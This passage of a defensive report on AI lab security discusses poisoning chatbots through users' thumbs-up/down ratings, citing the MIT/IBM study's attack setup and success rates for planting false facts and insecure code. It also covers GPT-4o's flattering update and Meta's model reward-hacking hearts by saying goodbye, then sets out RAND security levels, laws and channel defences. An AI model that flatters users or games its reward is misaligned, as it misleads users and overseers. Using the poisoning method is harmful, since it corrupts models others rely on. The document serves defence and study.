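- r is positive if training has made the answer more likely, and negative if it has made the answer less likely.
- z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy on that prompt across all possible answers.
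- β sets the balance between following the ratings and staying close to the frozen copy. It was 0.1 in the study.
- σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5.
- E means the average over all the rated answers.

Before training, r and z₀ are both zero, so every rated answer contributes a loss of 0.5. If training doubles the probability of one answer and z₀ stays close to zero, r rises to about 0.69. If the user gave that answer a thumbs-up, its loss falls to about 0.483, and training keeps raising the answer's probability. If the user gave it a thumbs-down, its loss rises to about 0.517, and training lowers the probability instead.

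The formula does not depend on who gave the rating or whether the answer is true, so a lab that cares about either has to check it before using the rating in the formula.

### One dishonest user in a laboratory

Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small model whose weights anyone can download. In the basic experiment, they trained it on 2,000 rated answers. A simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users.

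The attacker could choose the prompts and the ratings but could not write the answers, so they had to get the model to produce a false claim or unsafe code and then reward it. Earlier studies of poisoned preference data had generally let the attacker write the answers too, which a chatbot's users can't do.

The main test used multiple-choice questions. Each offered an honest answer and the attacker's version, and the attack counted as a success if the model gave the attacker's version a higher probability. The researchers also asked open-ended questions and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the answers.

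| What the attacker tried to teach | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| That an invented animal exists | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the variant of the attack | No effect in the standard tests |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect in the standard tests |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the attacker could also write the answers. The model then chose the false claims about invented animals 97% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a lab that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

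The open-ended results matter most for ordinary users, who seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. When the researchers trained the model on up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% from the attacker, it still answered open questions about the animals and the news much as it had before. But when they used 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, poisoned answers appeared 16% of the time, a result they call preliminary.

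Insecure code was the exception. The unsafe version left out a check that the program was talking to the genuine server. Hilel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to change how often it produced each version, whereas a new fact has to override what the model has already learned. If so, coding habits are a more worrying target than facts. Code that omits a security check usually runs normally, so the programmer has no reason to complain or press thumbs-down.

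The number of ratings the code attack needed is less certain. The later version of the study reports that the 53% came from the standard 200 altered ratings among 2,000, but the earlier version reports 2,000 among 5,000.

The researchers also repeated the test on invented animals with DPO and describe the effects as comparable, but the numbers look much weaker, at 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open-ended questions. These results support the claim that the problem isn't limited to KTO, but suggest that the training method makes a large difference.

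### Does the attacker need a share of the ratings or a number?

A popular chatbot's size protects it fairly well if an attacker needs to supply a fixed share of the ratings, since 200 ratings are 10% of 2,000 but only 0.02% of a million. But if a few hundred ratings are enough regardless of the total, one patient person could send them.

Hilel and colleagues think the number of altered ratings matters more than their proportion. They varied both for the false financial news, with 240 training runs for each combination. With 1,000 altered ratings, the attack succeeded 85% of the time when there were 2,000 honest ratings and 73% when there were 10,000. The later version of the study describes the 73% as a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 altered ratings, but the earlier version's figures are more detailed and probably right. Five times as much honest data therefore cut the success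 rate by 12 percentage points. That is surprisingly little protection, and nobody can say with confidence what would happen with ten million honest ratings.

Other studies differ on how much data an attacker must poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal, and in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. In a dataset of a million labels, 0.3% would be 3,000. By contrast, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker may need to add a large set of poisoned preferences. These findings may all be right, because changing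 a model's overall behaviour should take much more data than changing its answer to one question.

The honest ratings in the MIT study also did little to counter the false ones. They came from UltraFeedback, which the researchers chose because Zephyr had already trained on it, so it should barely change the model. They suggest that ordinary ratings on unrelated subjects can't cancel ratings that consistently favor one claim. At a lab, many real users would ask about interest rates and reward accurate answers, which would directly counter a false claim on that subject. Hardly anyone asks about a small company or an obscure medicine, so fewer honest ratings would counter a false claim about one.

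### What a lab's pipeline might do differently

The study assumes that a lab trains on users' ratings more or less as they arrive. A lab could instead mix them with the judgements of paid experts, give them a small weight, or use them only to find conversations for an employee to review. A simple filter might also catch this attack, because the false claim enters the conversation through the user's own prompt. The lab could drop positive ratings for responses that repeat what the user supplied. This would also remove honest ratings from people who had asked the model to edit or translate their own text, but the lab probably wouldn't need many of those.

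Hilel and colleagues did not change ChatGPT, Claude or any other deployed product. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate, and they contacted major providers about the problem. The ICLR conference lists the later version of *LLM Hypnosis*, which adds the open-ended tests and the DPO experiment. The work does not seem to have been independently replicated, and no one has publicly shown that a deployed chatbot repeats a falsehood because someone manipulated its ratings. The study establishes that an attacker can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to change more than a model's tone, which many researchers had doubted.

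### When honest ratings changed ChatGPT

OpenAI's overly flattering update to GPT-4o is better evidence about a real product, even though it involved no attack. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

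OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked good when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement estimates how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

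OpenAI's checks before release did not stop a flattering model from reaching users. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If a model has learned to please the people who rate it, their ratings won't reveal the problem. The expert testers were more useful because they were judging something other than whether the responses pleased them. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the quantitative results are good.

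The update showed that user ratings could change the released model and that OpenAI could release the result without noticing what was wrong. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the update reflected the tastes of a great many people who wanted roughly the same thing. A small group might not have been able to change the model as much.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

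Meta has measured the same effect more precisely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart. They then trained versions of a Llama model with different weights on that prediction and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
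|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users, again acting in good faith, often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

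Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so Meta had to oversample those messages to get 100,000 into a training set of a million examples. An attacker's false hearts would therefore be mixed with far fewer honest ones than the chatbot's traffic would suggest. Meta also did little filtering and deliberately kept hostile examples in the data, relying on the separate safety reward to correct for them.

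That was a sensible way to address Meta's problem, which was that users disliked proper refusals. A safety model can recognise instructions for making a weapon regardless of who gave them a heart. It is much less likely to flag a false but harmless-sounding claim about a company.

### Spammers have done this to Gmail

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how spammers tried to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

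Spammers had a clear reason to go to this trouble, since every message that got through could earn money. The rewards from poisoning a chatbot are less certain, because the attacker may wait months for the next model and can't be sure the lab used the ratings. But more people now ask chatbots what to buy and which software to install, so the rewards are growing.

Negative ratings can do damage too. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the ranking of CNN's app. A company could similarly give a thumbs-down to every answer that recommends a competitor. The answers would be accurate, so fact-checking them would not reveal the manipulation.

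### Paid raters who made things up

The theft at Mercor put paid experts' personal data at risk. Scale AI, which also supplies labs with paid feedback, had problems with the feedback itself.

In 2025 the magazine Inc. reported on internal documents about a Scale AI programme that supplied expert work to Google. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Some submitted gibberish or false information, and others text from ChatGPT. Projects often called for advanced degrees, but a former manager told Inc. that nobody verified them. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

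Scale AI disputes the story. A spokesperson said the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. Former contractors said there was too much spam to catch. Landymore speculates that the spam might explain mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but there is no public evidence that it affected any Google model.

These spammers apparently wanted money and didn't care what the model learned, but the same weaknesses would have let in someone trying to manipulate it. Deliberate ratings do more harm than careless ones, because random errors partly cancel out while an attacker's ratings all push the same way. An attacker might do more damage with one expert account than with many free ones, since a lab presumably gives a paid specialist's judgement more weight than a stranger's thumbs-up.

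Scale AI also kept confidential training materials in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and some of the files could be edited, according to a Business Insider investigation described in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). If the editable files included instructions to raters, an outsider could have changed what honest experts rewarded without submitting any ratings. There are no reports that anyone did this.

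### Limits per account

Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users from supplying a large part of the training data. Suppose a chatbot receives 50 ratings on a rare topic in a month, 25 from one account and one each from 25 other accounts. Without this safeguard, one account could supply half the ratings used for training on that topic.

| Rule | The busy account's share |
|---|---|
| Every rating counts fully | 25 of 50, or 50% |
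| An account's second rating counts half, its third a third, and so on | About 13% |
| One rating per account | 1 of 26, or about 4% |

The middle rule preserves some of the information in ratings from a user who knows the topic well and has rated 25 different answers. The strictest rule discards nearly all of that information, but it also leaves the attacker with almost no influence.

Either rule has to apply to each topic separately. Twenty-five ratings in a month is normal for someone who uses a chatbot all day, so a limit of, say, 100 ratings per account would not affect this attacker. To notice that all 25 concern the same obscure subject, the lab needs to sort ratings by topic before counting them.

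Per-account limits do little against someone with many accounts. If the attacker in the example sends the 25 ratings from 25 accounts, a limit of one rating per account still leaves them with half the total. Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a busy market in fake accounts. The limits also fail against real people acting together, like the 4chan users.

The limit still makes manipulation harder, because someone who wanted to place 250 ratings on one topic would need 250 accounts instead of one. Those accounts may share a payment card, a sign-up date or a pattern of activity, which could help the lab find them. The lab could also count only ratings from accounts that are at least some months old or that pay for the service. That would add time or expense to each false account, but favoring paid accounts would also give wealthier users more influence over the model.

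These checks require the lab to know which ratings came from the same account. A lab that separates feedback from users' IDs, as Anthropic does, can apply the limit before separating them, or replace each ID with a random code that links an account's ratings without identifying its owner.

### Holding ratings back for review

A lab can wait a few weeks before training on new ratings to see whether a burst of interest in a topic continues and whether the accounts behind it turn out to be fake. Waiting also makes it harder for an attacker to learn what worked. Ratings are most useful over the long run, so the delay does little harm.

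Reviewers can read the few hundred strangest rated conversations, though not all of the millions. A topic deserves review if it suddenly attracts many ratings, if most of them come from new accounts, or if the rated answers contain a factual claim that the current model wouldn't make when asked plainly. The reviewer can then check the claim against other sources, which would take a minute for the 9% fall in share prices that the attacker invented in the MIT study.

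Automatic filters are a weaker substitute. *DPOison-VL* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, found that filters were poor at telling poisoned preferences from clean ones. Altering the images before training sometimes meant the attacker needed more poisoned examples, but it did not reliably stop the attack.

### Comparing the model before and after

Bursztein also suggests comparing each newly trained model with the previous one and requiring the new model to pass a fixed set of test cases before release. Both are good ideas, but what they catch depends on the questions. A fixed test can't include a false claim that nobody has thought of yet. The altered Zephyr passed a general knowledge test, and OpenAI's tests missed flattery because none measured it.

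If a topic received an unusual number of new ratings, the lab can ask both the old and new models plain questions about it and read the answers that changed. It should include open-ended questions and requests for code, since the MIT study got very different results from different kinds of question. Reviewers should judge the answers on accuracy and security rather than personal preference, or they may repeat the mistake in OpenAI's A/B test.

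A lab that finds a bad change in its model can test whether a suspicious batch of ratings caused it by training a second copy without that batch and seeing whether the change disappears. This is expensive for a very large model, but running the test on a smaller one may give a useful hint. The lab should also keep the previous model ready to use, as OpenAI did, because restoring it is much quicker than finding and removing the bad data.

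### The risk to honest minorities

Every defence that removes unusual ratings will sometimes remove honest ones. A patient with a rare disease may give a thumbs-down to advice that most people would find good. Speakers of a small language may join in the same month because a newspaper mentioned the chatbot, and then rate the same few mistakes. Their ratings can be hard for a filter to distinguish from those of an attacker with many accounts.

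Yang and colleagues' proposed defence makes the cost easy to see. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who secretly reverses some of the preferences in a set of paired answers. Their method doesn't try to find the reversed pairs. It gives each pair a score:

s = β · ‖ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)‖

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two answers to prompt x, ψ turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers that describes them, and the double bars measure how far apart the two lists are. As in KTO, β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. A high score means reversing the preference would have a large effect on training. The score is the same whichever answer the rater preferred, so the attacker can't hide a pair by reversing it. The lab then removes or gives less weight to the K pairs with the highest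 scores, where K is the largest number of reversals it expects.

The researchers tested this on 160,000 pairs after reversing 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. When the reversed pairs were the most influential ones, removing them cut the measured gap between the model and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018, where zero would mean no difference. Against a more carefully targeted attack, the gap was only 9.3% smaller with removal than with a similar method that kept all the pairs.

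The lab has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the lab discards honest data. If the lab removes 48,000 pairs, as in the test, but the attacker has reversed only 1,600, at least 46,400 of the removed pairs are honest. The removed pairs are those whose two answers differed most, so they may be the most informative about people's preferences. Yang and colleagues found that when attacks are small, the defence can do more harm than the attack. Their guarantee also covers only a simplified type of model and only reversed preferences, whereas the attacker in the MIT study added new conversations.

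Scale AI's response to spam was much cruder. Inc. found guidelines that called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. That would have excluded honest experts along with the spammers, and a model trained on the remaining data would have learned less from people in those countries. The exposed files that Ticong describes listed workers whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned". A paid worker who loses an income will probably complain, but chatbot users will never find out that a lab is ignoring their ratings.

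A lab can reduce this risk by treating facts and preferences differently. When unusual ratings support a factual claim, a reviewer can check the claim, and it doesn't matter how few people made it. Reviewers can't check ratings about tone, politics or taste this way, so the lab should look for signs that the accounts are fake and keep the ratings if it finds none. It can also have people who know the language or subject read a random sample of the ratings its filters reject. If most of those ratings are honest, the filters are too strict.

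## Separation and verification for companies that hold model weights

Filters for dishonest ratings, like filters for malicious email, let some bad material through and block some honest material. A lab therefore also has to limit what a hostile message can reach once it is inside. Several published frameworks and laws help with this, although most were written with model weights in mind rather than support desks.

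### RAND's five security levels

The best-known framework is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with about 30 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack | Some measures relevant to public channels |
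|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Least privilege, SSO, a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Email security tools, phishing drills, bug bounties, vendor reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Disabled links in outside emails, no permanent access to weights |
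| 4 | Most state hacking operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Staff devices with very few functions |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures below it. RAND offers them as advice and not as a standard that a company can formally pass.

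RAND considers only the theft of weights, and deliberately leaves out the poisoning of training data and prompt injection that doesn't make a system run code. It doesn't mention support desks, forums or user ratings in its list of attacks or its summary of measures, but some entries clearly apply to them, including social engineering, bribery and vendors with access to information.

One of RAND's level 3 rules requires any supplier that could reach a lab's sensitive material to be about as secure as the lab itself. Applying it would have exposed the problem with OpenAI's forum, whose login tokens could lead to OpenAI's code. OpenAI would have had to hold Discourse to the standard it set for its own code or, with much less work, issue tokens that couldn't reach that code.

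RAND's level 2 rules ban personal use of work devices. This would help against emails like those SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI employees' personal addresses. If nobody read personal mail on a work laptop, a malicious file in a personal inbox couldn't reach it, though the employee's home computer would still be at risk.

Level 2 also requires a lab to keep weights on servers and never on laptops. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on the highest level, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected this to become less common. At a lab that still allows it, an attacker could steal a whole model if one researcher opens a malicious attachment.

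#### Letting data out slowly

At level 3, RAND suggests several ways for researchers to work with weights without being able to copy them. In one, researchers can run any code on the server that holds the weights, but the server's output is limited to a very low rate. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to copy a one-terabyte model.

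A compressed or partial copy may also be dangerous, so RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole. At one-tenth the size, copying would still take about 28 years.

This protection works even if the thief has tricked an employee, stolen a login or bribed someone, so it is useful against attacks through any public channel. But it depends on the size of what is being stolen. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour still lets out roughly 65,000 words of plain text in that time, so it would do almost nothing to protect a lab's research.

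### Protecting research

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the research techniques and know-how that make models better. It lists 44 ways to steal them, identified with the help of 20 experts.

Their work comes closer to addressing public channels than the 2024 framework does. It names technical forums as a place where someone can draw information out of employees through apparently innocent conversation. Without any break-in, an engineer who answers a user's question about why a model behaves oddly may reveal something about how the lab trained it.

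The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and badly configured systems or use social engineering, because these attacks rely mainly on mistakes by the defender. This fits what happened with OpenAI's forum. The first flaw took considerable skill to exploit, but the excessive permissions behind it were OpenAI's mistake.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that each person sees only the parts they need. They warn that AI assistants can undermine it. An assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal a restricted method to an employee who couldn't open the original file. A lab that gives staff an assistant for searching support tickets should therefore apply each employee's own permissions to every search.

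### Plans for level 5

In 2024, RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and thought a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was lead author of the 2024 framework, later proposed a national effort to reach that level.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements meant to enable labs to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but the draft notes that this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

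Under the draft, a lab trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections and no publicly accessible parts. The weights are kept in even more restricted areas of that network, and sensitive operations on them need approval from two people. The draft is meant for a lab whose models mainly do AI research for the lab itself. It doesn't explain how such a lab could also offer those models to millions of customers.

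A support desk, a forum and a bug bounty can stay outside that network, but user feedback has to enter if the lab wants to train on it. The draft therefore matters most for feedback. It requires all outside data to go first to a separate staging area, where software screens it for attempts to manipulate a model. Data that passes can move to the internal systems, and people review either everything the software flags or a sample.

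Thiergart and colleagues admit that this screening is weak and call reliable detection "an open research problem". They still require the screening, along with investment in better methods. The requirement seems reasonable because even a poor filter gives a lab time to notice a problem before training begins.

### What labs have promised

Anthropic's safety policy has security standards, which guard the model, and deployment standards, which limit misuse by users. It requires stricter standards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic first adopted the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025.

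Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must approve access to weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Staff computers run only approved programs. This could help against an email like the one to OpenAI's staff, because an unfamiliar trojan wouldn't be approved, but some malware hides inside approved programs.

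Anthropic also lets some customers use models without the usual filters on dangerous answers. It says it vets these users by hand, checking that their organisation is legitimate and looks after its own security. The 50,000 people at its feedback vendors who had access to models without the biology classifiers had not been vetted this way. A lab has to vet everyone who has this kind of access, including people who got it through a mistaken setting.

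Anthropic has since revised its policy, so the 2025 measures are not a full account of what it now promises.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends about RAND's security level 2 for most models that could help someone cause serious harm, and higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework instead describes its own security controls, including layered defences and restricted access. Both companies' commitments focus on protecting the models, so they protect support data and forum accounts only indirectly.

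### What the law requires

These commitments began as voluntary, but some security duties are binding. None of the AI security rules listed here specifically covers support desks, forums or the use of ratings in training.

| Rule | Binding? | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
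| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the Act | Email filtering, strong logins, protection of unreleased weights, checks on insiders |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, among other things |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, for companies that handle the data of people in the EU | Secure storage of personal data, and deletion when the company no longer needs it |

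The code of practice comes closest to addressing emails like the one sent to OpenAI's staff, because it recommends filtering messages for suspicious attachments and links. It also supports bug bounties and suggests collecting user feedback to monitor a released model. The code therefore gives labs another reason to keep their public channels open, but little guidance on protecting the training process from what arrives through them.

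Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, such as a promise to give separate accounts to staff who handle weights. The law could also discourage developers from making specific promises.

California's incident-reporting rules, as enacted in SB 53, cover unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury. Neither Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code nor the theft of customer details from Mixpanel would have met that test.

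For support data, GDPR is probably more important than any AI law. It makes a lab responsible for vendors that process data on its behalf, and the contract must require the vendor to delete or return the data when the service ends. US states also have data breach laws, which is why Meta had to notify Maine about the Instagram takeovers.

### Why a good filter isn't enough

Suppose a lab receives 200,000 support tickets a month and 20 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious tickets and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones.

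| | Malicious | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | about 2,000 | about 2,019 |
| Passed | 1 | about 197,980 | about 197,981 |
| Total | 20 | 199,980 | 200,000 |

This is a good filter, but fewer than 1% of the tickets it flags are malicious (19 ÷ 2,019 ≈ 0.94%). A reviewer will see about 105 genuine tickets for every malicious one and may come to expect false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly clears one in 20 of the malicious tickets, roughly one more gets through each month.

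The ticket the filter missed is even harder for staff to spot, because it is one of about 198,000 that look safe. Training can't make support workers suspicious enough to find it without leaving them unable to help customers.

If 20 malicious tickets arrive each month, a filter that catches 95% of them would miss an average of 12 a year. The chance of catching all 20 in a given month is about 36% (0.95²⁰) if the filter's mistakes are independent.

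The lab could make the filter stricter. If it caught 99% of malicious tickets but wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, it would miss two or three malicious tickets a year and raise about 10,000 false alarms a month. The workload would increase fivefold, and an attacker would still get in occasionally.

The average also doesn't show which tickets get through. Most malicious messages are probably crude copies of messages the filter has seen before. A group that has prepared one careful email for one lab will try to make it look ordinary, so a ticket the filter misses is likely to be among the most dangerous.

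The lab should therefore open every attachment in isolation, whether or not the filter has flagged it. If one malicious file in 100 escapes from the isolated machine, then with 12 missed tickets a year the lab could expect an escape about once every eight years. That estimate is too optimistic, because an attacker skilled enough to build a file that escapes is also more likely to get it past the filter.

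Under RAND's stricter test, a lab at level 3 needs two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. In the example, the lab would have to assume that the filter catches nothing and all 240 malicious tickets a year reach the isolated machine. At the same failure rate, two or three would escape each year, so the lab would need better isolation or another barrier between that machine and anything valuable. RAND recommends four such layers at level 4 and eight at level 5.

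### Practices for each channel

Most of the practices below already have support in a framework, although their authors often had another use in mind.

| Practice | A failure it answers | Closest recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Open attachments only in isolated systems | The malicious attachment at Sumsub | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on isolated browsing; Thiergart and colleagues on staging areas |
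| Keep staff addresses out of support | The emails to OpenAI's staff | None directly; the EU code recommends filtering email |
| Give forum logins no rights elsewhere | The takeover of OpenAI employees' accounts | RAND on least privilege |
| Use separate staff accounts and devices for sensitive work | The route from the forum to OpenAI's code | RAND on dedicated machines for weights |
| Issue narrow credentials that expire quickly | The old publishing token at Cline | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on temporary privileges |
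| Delete vendor data early | The ID images at Discord's support provider | GDPR; EFF's advice to store less |
| Confirm account changes out of band | The Instagram takeovers | Proofpoint's advice on unexpected requests |
| Hold feedback back before training | The flattering update to GPT-4o | Thiergart and colleagues on staging areas |

#### Attachments and staff email

When a customer sends a file, the support system can store it somewhere that can't run it. A disposable machine then opens the file and makes a picture or plain-text copy, which is all the support worker sees. The machine has no company logins for malware to steal, and the system deletes the machine afterward.

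The same should happen to files in later replies, since a customer can copy other people into a ticket. An engineer who needs the original file, for example because a crash report is not usable as a picture, can open it on another disposable machine.

A plain-text copy can still contain a prompt injection, so this process doesn't protect an AI agent that reads the ticket. The agent needs its own limits on what it can open and do.

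Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend related precautions for people who work with sensitive research. Macros, which are small programs inside documents, should be off by default in office programs. Staff should browse the web in a separate browser profile or virtual machine, or on a dedicated device, so that a hostile page can't reach their research.

Isolation in the support system doesn't help if a customer writes directly to a researcher. Support staff can answer from a shared address and keep colleagues' names and addresses out of their replies. Researchers can give each published paper its own contact address that forwards to a monitored queue. The mail system can also move any message from an unknown sender that has an attachment into the support desk's isolated viewer.

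A determined attacker can still find email addresses, because old papers remain online and many companies form addresses in a predictable way. Hiding addresses mainly reduces the number of messages from strangers that arrive where no support system can check them.

#### Logins and devices

A researcher at a lab might need three identities: one for posting in public, one for ordinary office work, and one for sensitive research or weights. The public account should have no connection to the company's chat, code or AI coding tools.

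The most sensitive identity should work only on a separate device. Otherwise, malware that arrives through the office account can remain on the device until the researcher logs in with the sensitive identity. RAND's rule on dedicated machines applies to the servers that store weights and the keys that protect them, so requiring separate staff devices goes beyond that rule.

Labs can test the boundaries automatically. After every change to the login system, a program can take a forum token and try it on each internal service. Every service should reject it. This test would probably have found OpenAI's mistake before Hacktron did, and it doesn't require anyone to attack a real forum.

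Support engineers rarely need special access to a model to investigate a complaint about its answers. RAND suggests that an ordinary product can use a connection that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. Engineers can use the same connection as customers, so a convincing fake bug report can't lead them to open a more dangerous connection.

RAND's researchers were particularly concerned about emergency accounts that bypass the usual controls. Legal staff sometimes have them to comply with official requests. At a lab, the same people may read messages from anyone who claims to be a regulator or police officer. The employee who receives such a request shouldn't also have access to an emergency account, and a second person should call the agency at a published number before anyone uses the account.

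#### Temporary credentials

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving administrators special privileges only for a stated task and removing those privileges automatically afterwards. The same rule works for support workers, whose access to a customer's record can end when the ticket closes.

A thief who steals a credential at a random point in its lifetime can use it for an average of 45 days if it lasts 90 days, or 30 minutes if it lasts an hour. Thirty minutes is still enough time for an automated attack, so a lab gains little by replacing a permanent key to everything with an hourly one. The credential should also grant only limited access.

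#### Vendors

Deleting tickets sooner can greatly reduce the size of a breach. If the lab in the earlier example sends all 200,000 monthly tickets to a vendor that keeps them for two years, an intruder could eventually find 4.8 million. A three-month limit would cut that by 87.5%, to 600,000.

The lab can keep older tickets itself if it needs them for a dispute or to study recurring faults. It then has to protect them, but the vendor's staff can no longer access them. The lab should also check that the vendor has tickets deleted from backups and from any other companies it uses, because a promise to delete them from the main database may not cover those copies.

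#### Account changes

A lab should require out-of-band confirmation for any change that could give someone else control of an account. Such changes include a new email address, a new administrator for a business account, and a new device that can approve logins. The confirmation has to go to a contact that was on file before the request arrived.

For a large business customer, the lab can require approval from two existing administrators. RAND likewise recommends two-person approval for changes to sensitive code at level 3, because an attacker who has deceived or captured one person still needs another.

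Someone who has lost access to every old contact method may need a slower review. In the meantime, the lab could let them freeze the account's API keys and data exports. An impostor could abuse the freeze to disrupt a business, so anyone who is still logged in should be able to reverse it after proving their identity again.

#### Feedback

The staging area proposed by Thiergart and colleagues needs some adjustment for ratings. Their draft concentrates on hostile content, such as a document that contains an attack, but someone may attach a dishonest thumbs-up to an ordinary conversation. The lab therefore has to compare ratings across accounts and topics while they are in the staging area.

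Labs also benefit from adding feedback to training data in fixed batches instead of continuously. A named employee can approve each batch, and the lab can keep a record of its contents that it can consult if the next model behaves strangely.

### Costs

If 10% of the lab's 200,000 monthly tickets include an attachment and the isolated viewer adds 30 seconds to each, isolation takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Reviewing the filter's 2,019 alarms for five minutes each would take about as long. Isolation is probably the better use of that time, because it protects against malicious tickets that nobody suspects.

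Frustration may be the larger problem. If the viewer is slow or can't open a common type of file, a support worker may ask the customer to send the file to the worker's own email address, which bypasses the system. Engineers have to keep working on the system so that the safe route is easier than the unsafe one.

Separation can also distance researchers from the people who use their products. A researcher may see signs of a problem with the model in a complaint that seems trivial to a support worker. Labs can preserve much of this insight by giving researchers plain-text copies of complaints with the customer's details removed. Researchers can still talk to users, provided they don't take files from them or discuss unpublished methods.

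Stricter channels may bring in fewer reports. A customer with a minor fault may give up if a form is too long, and a security researcher may publish a flaw instead of struggling to report it. Most of the practices above, including isolated viewing, narrow tokens and early deletion, avoid this problem because they happen after the person submits the report.

A lab that asks for a passport before restoring an account may stop some impostors, but it also builds up a store of passports that can be stolen, as happened at Discord's support provider. The lab can usually ask instead for evidence it can check against its existing records, such as control of an old device or the original payment card.

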